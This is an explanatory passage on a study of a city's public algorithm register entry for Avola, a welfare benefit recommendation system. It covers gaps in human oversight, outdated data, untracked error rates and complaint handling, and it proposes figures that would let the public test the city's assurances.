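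The researchers worked with four municipal employees, two people from ombudsman offices (which handle complaints against the city) and two from civil society organisations. None was a caseworker or applicant, so the study identifies questions the register leaves open but does not measure how often staff miss errors.

One participant pointed out that the register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers make decisions. Quality assurance staff check whether caseworkers were justified in departing from Avola's recommendation, and caseworkers may have to write a justification while short of time. De Troya and colleagues do not report how much time caseworkers have or how often they depart from the recommendation, so it is unclear whether caseworkers have the final say in practice or hardly ever use that power.

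An ombudsman employee suggested that the government records Avola relies on could be out of date. If the population register still lists a partner who has moved out, Avola could apply the law correctly and still wrongly refuse the benefit because of the partner's income. To catch this mistake, a caseworker would have to ask who lives in the home, because rereading the rule would not reveal it. De Troya and colleagues suggest that caseworkers may trust Avola too much because it seems to simply implement the law.

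The register contains only the word "Yes" for each of the city's two assessments of Avola, one on privacy and one on fundamental rights. The city let the researchers read the fundamental rights assessment. They found no evidence of rights violations, but they also found that the city did not track error rates. When asked which measures of error it used, the city had answered that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to" them. The supplier may test Avola more thoroughly than this document shows. But without an error rate, neither a caseworker nor an ombudsman can check the city's claim that errors are rare.

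Complaints go to the caseworker responsible for the case, and it is unclear whether anyone looks for patterns among them. The city could publish a few figures to make its assurances easier to test.

| Assurance | Figures that would help to test it |
|---|---|
| The caseworker has the final say | Typical minutes per case, share of recommendations that caseworkers reject, and share of those rejections that quality staff reverse |
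| The city has assessed the risks | Date of the assessment, version of the software and error rate in a checked sample |
| Applicants can complain | Number of complaints about each rule, and number that led to a change in the software |

From December 2027, public bodies in the EU will have to describe their human oversight measures when they assess how a new high-risk system affects fundamental rights. A city could meet that duty by repeating that the caseworker decides, but figures on how often quality staff reverse caseworkers' departures from the algorithm's recommendations would be more useful to caseworkers and the public. A caseworker who knows that quality staff reversed only three of the last 200 departures has more reason to act on a doubt than one who knows only that somebody will check.
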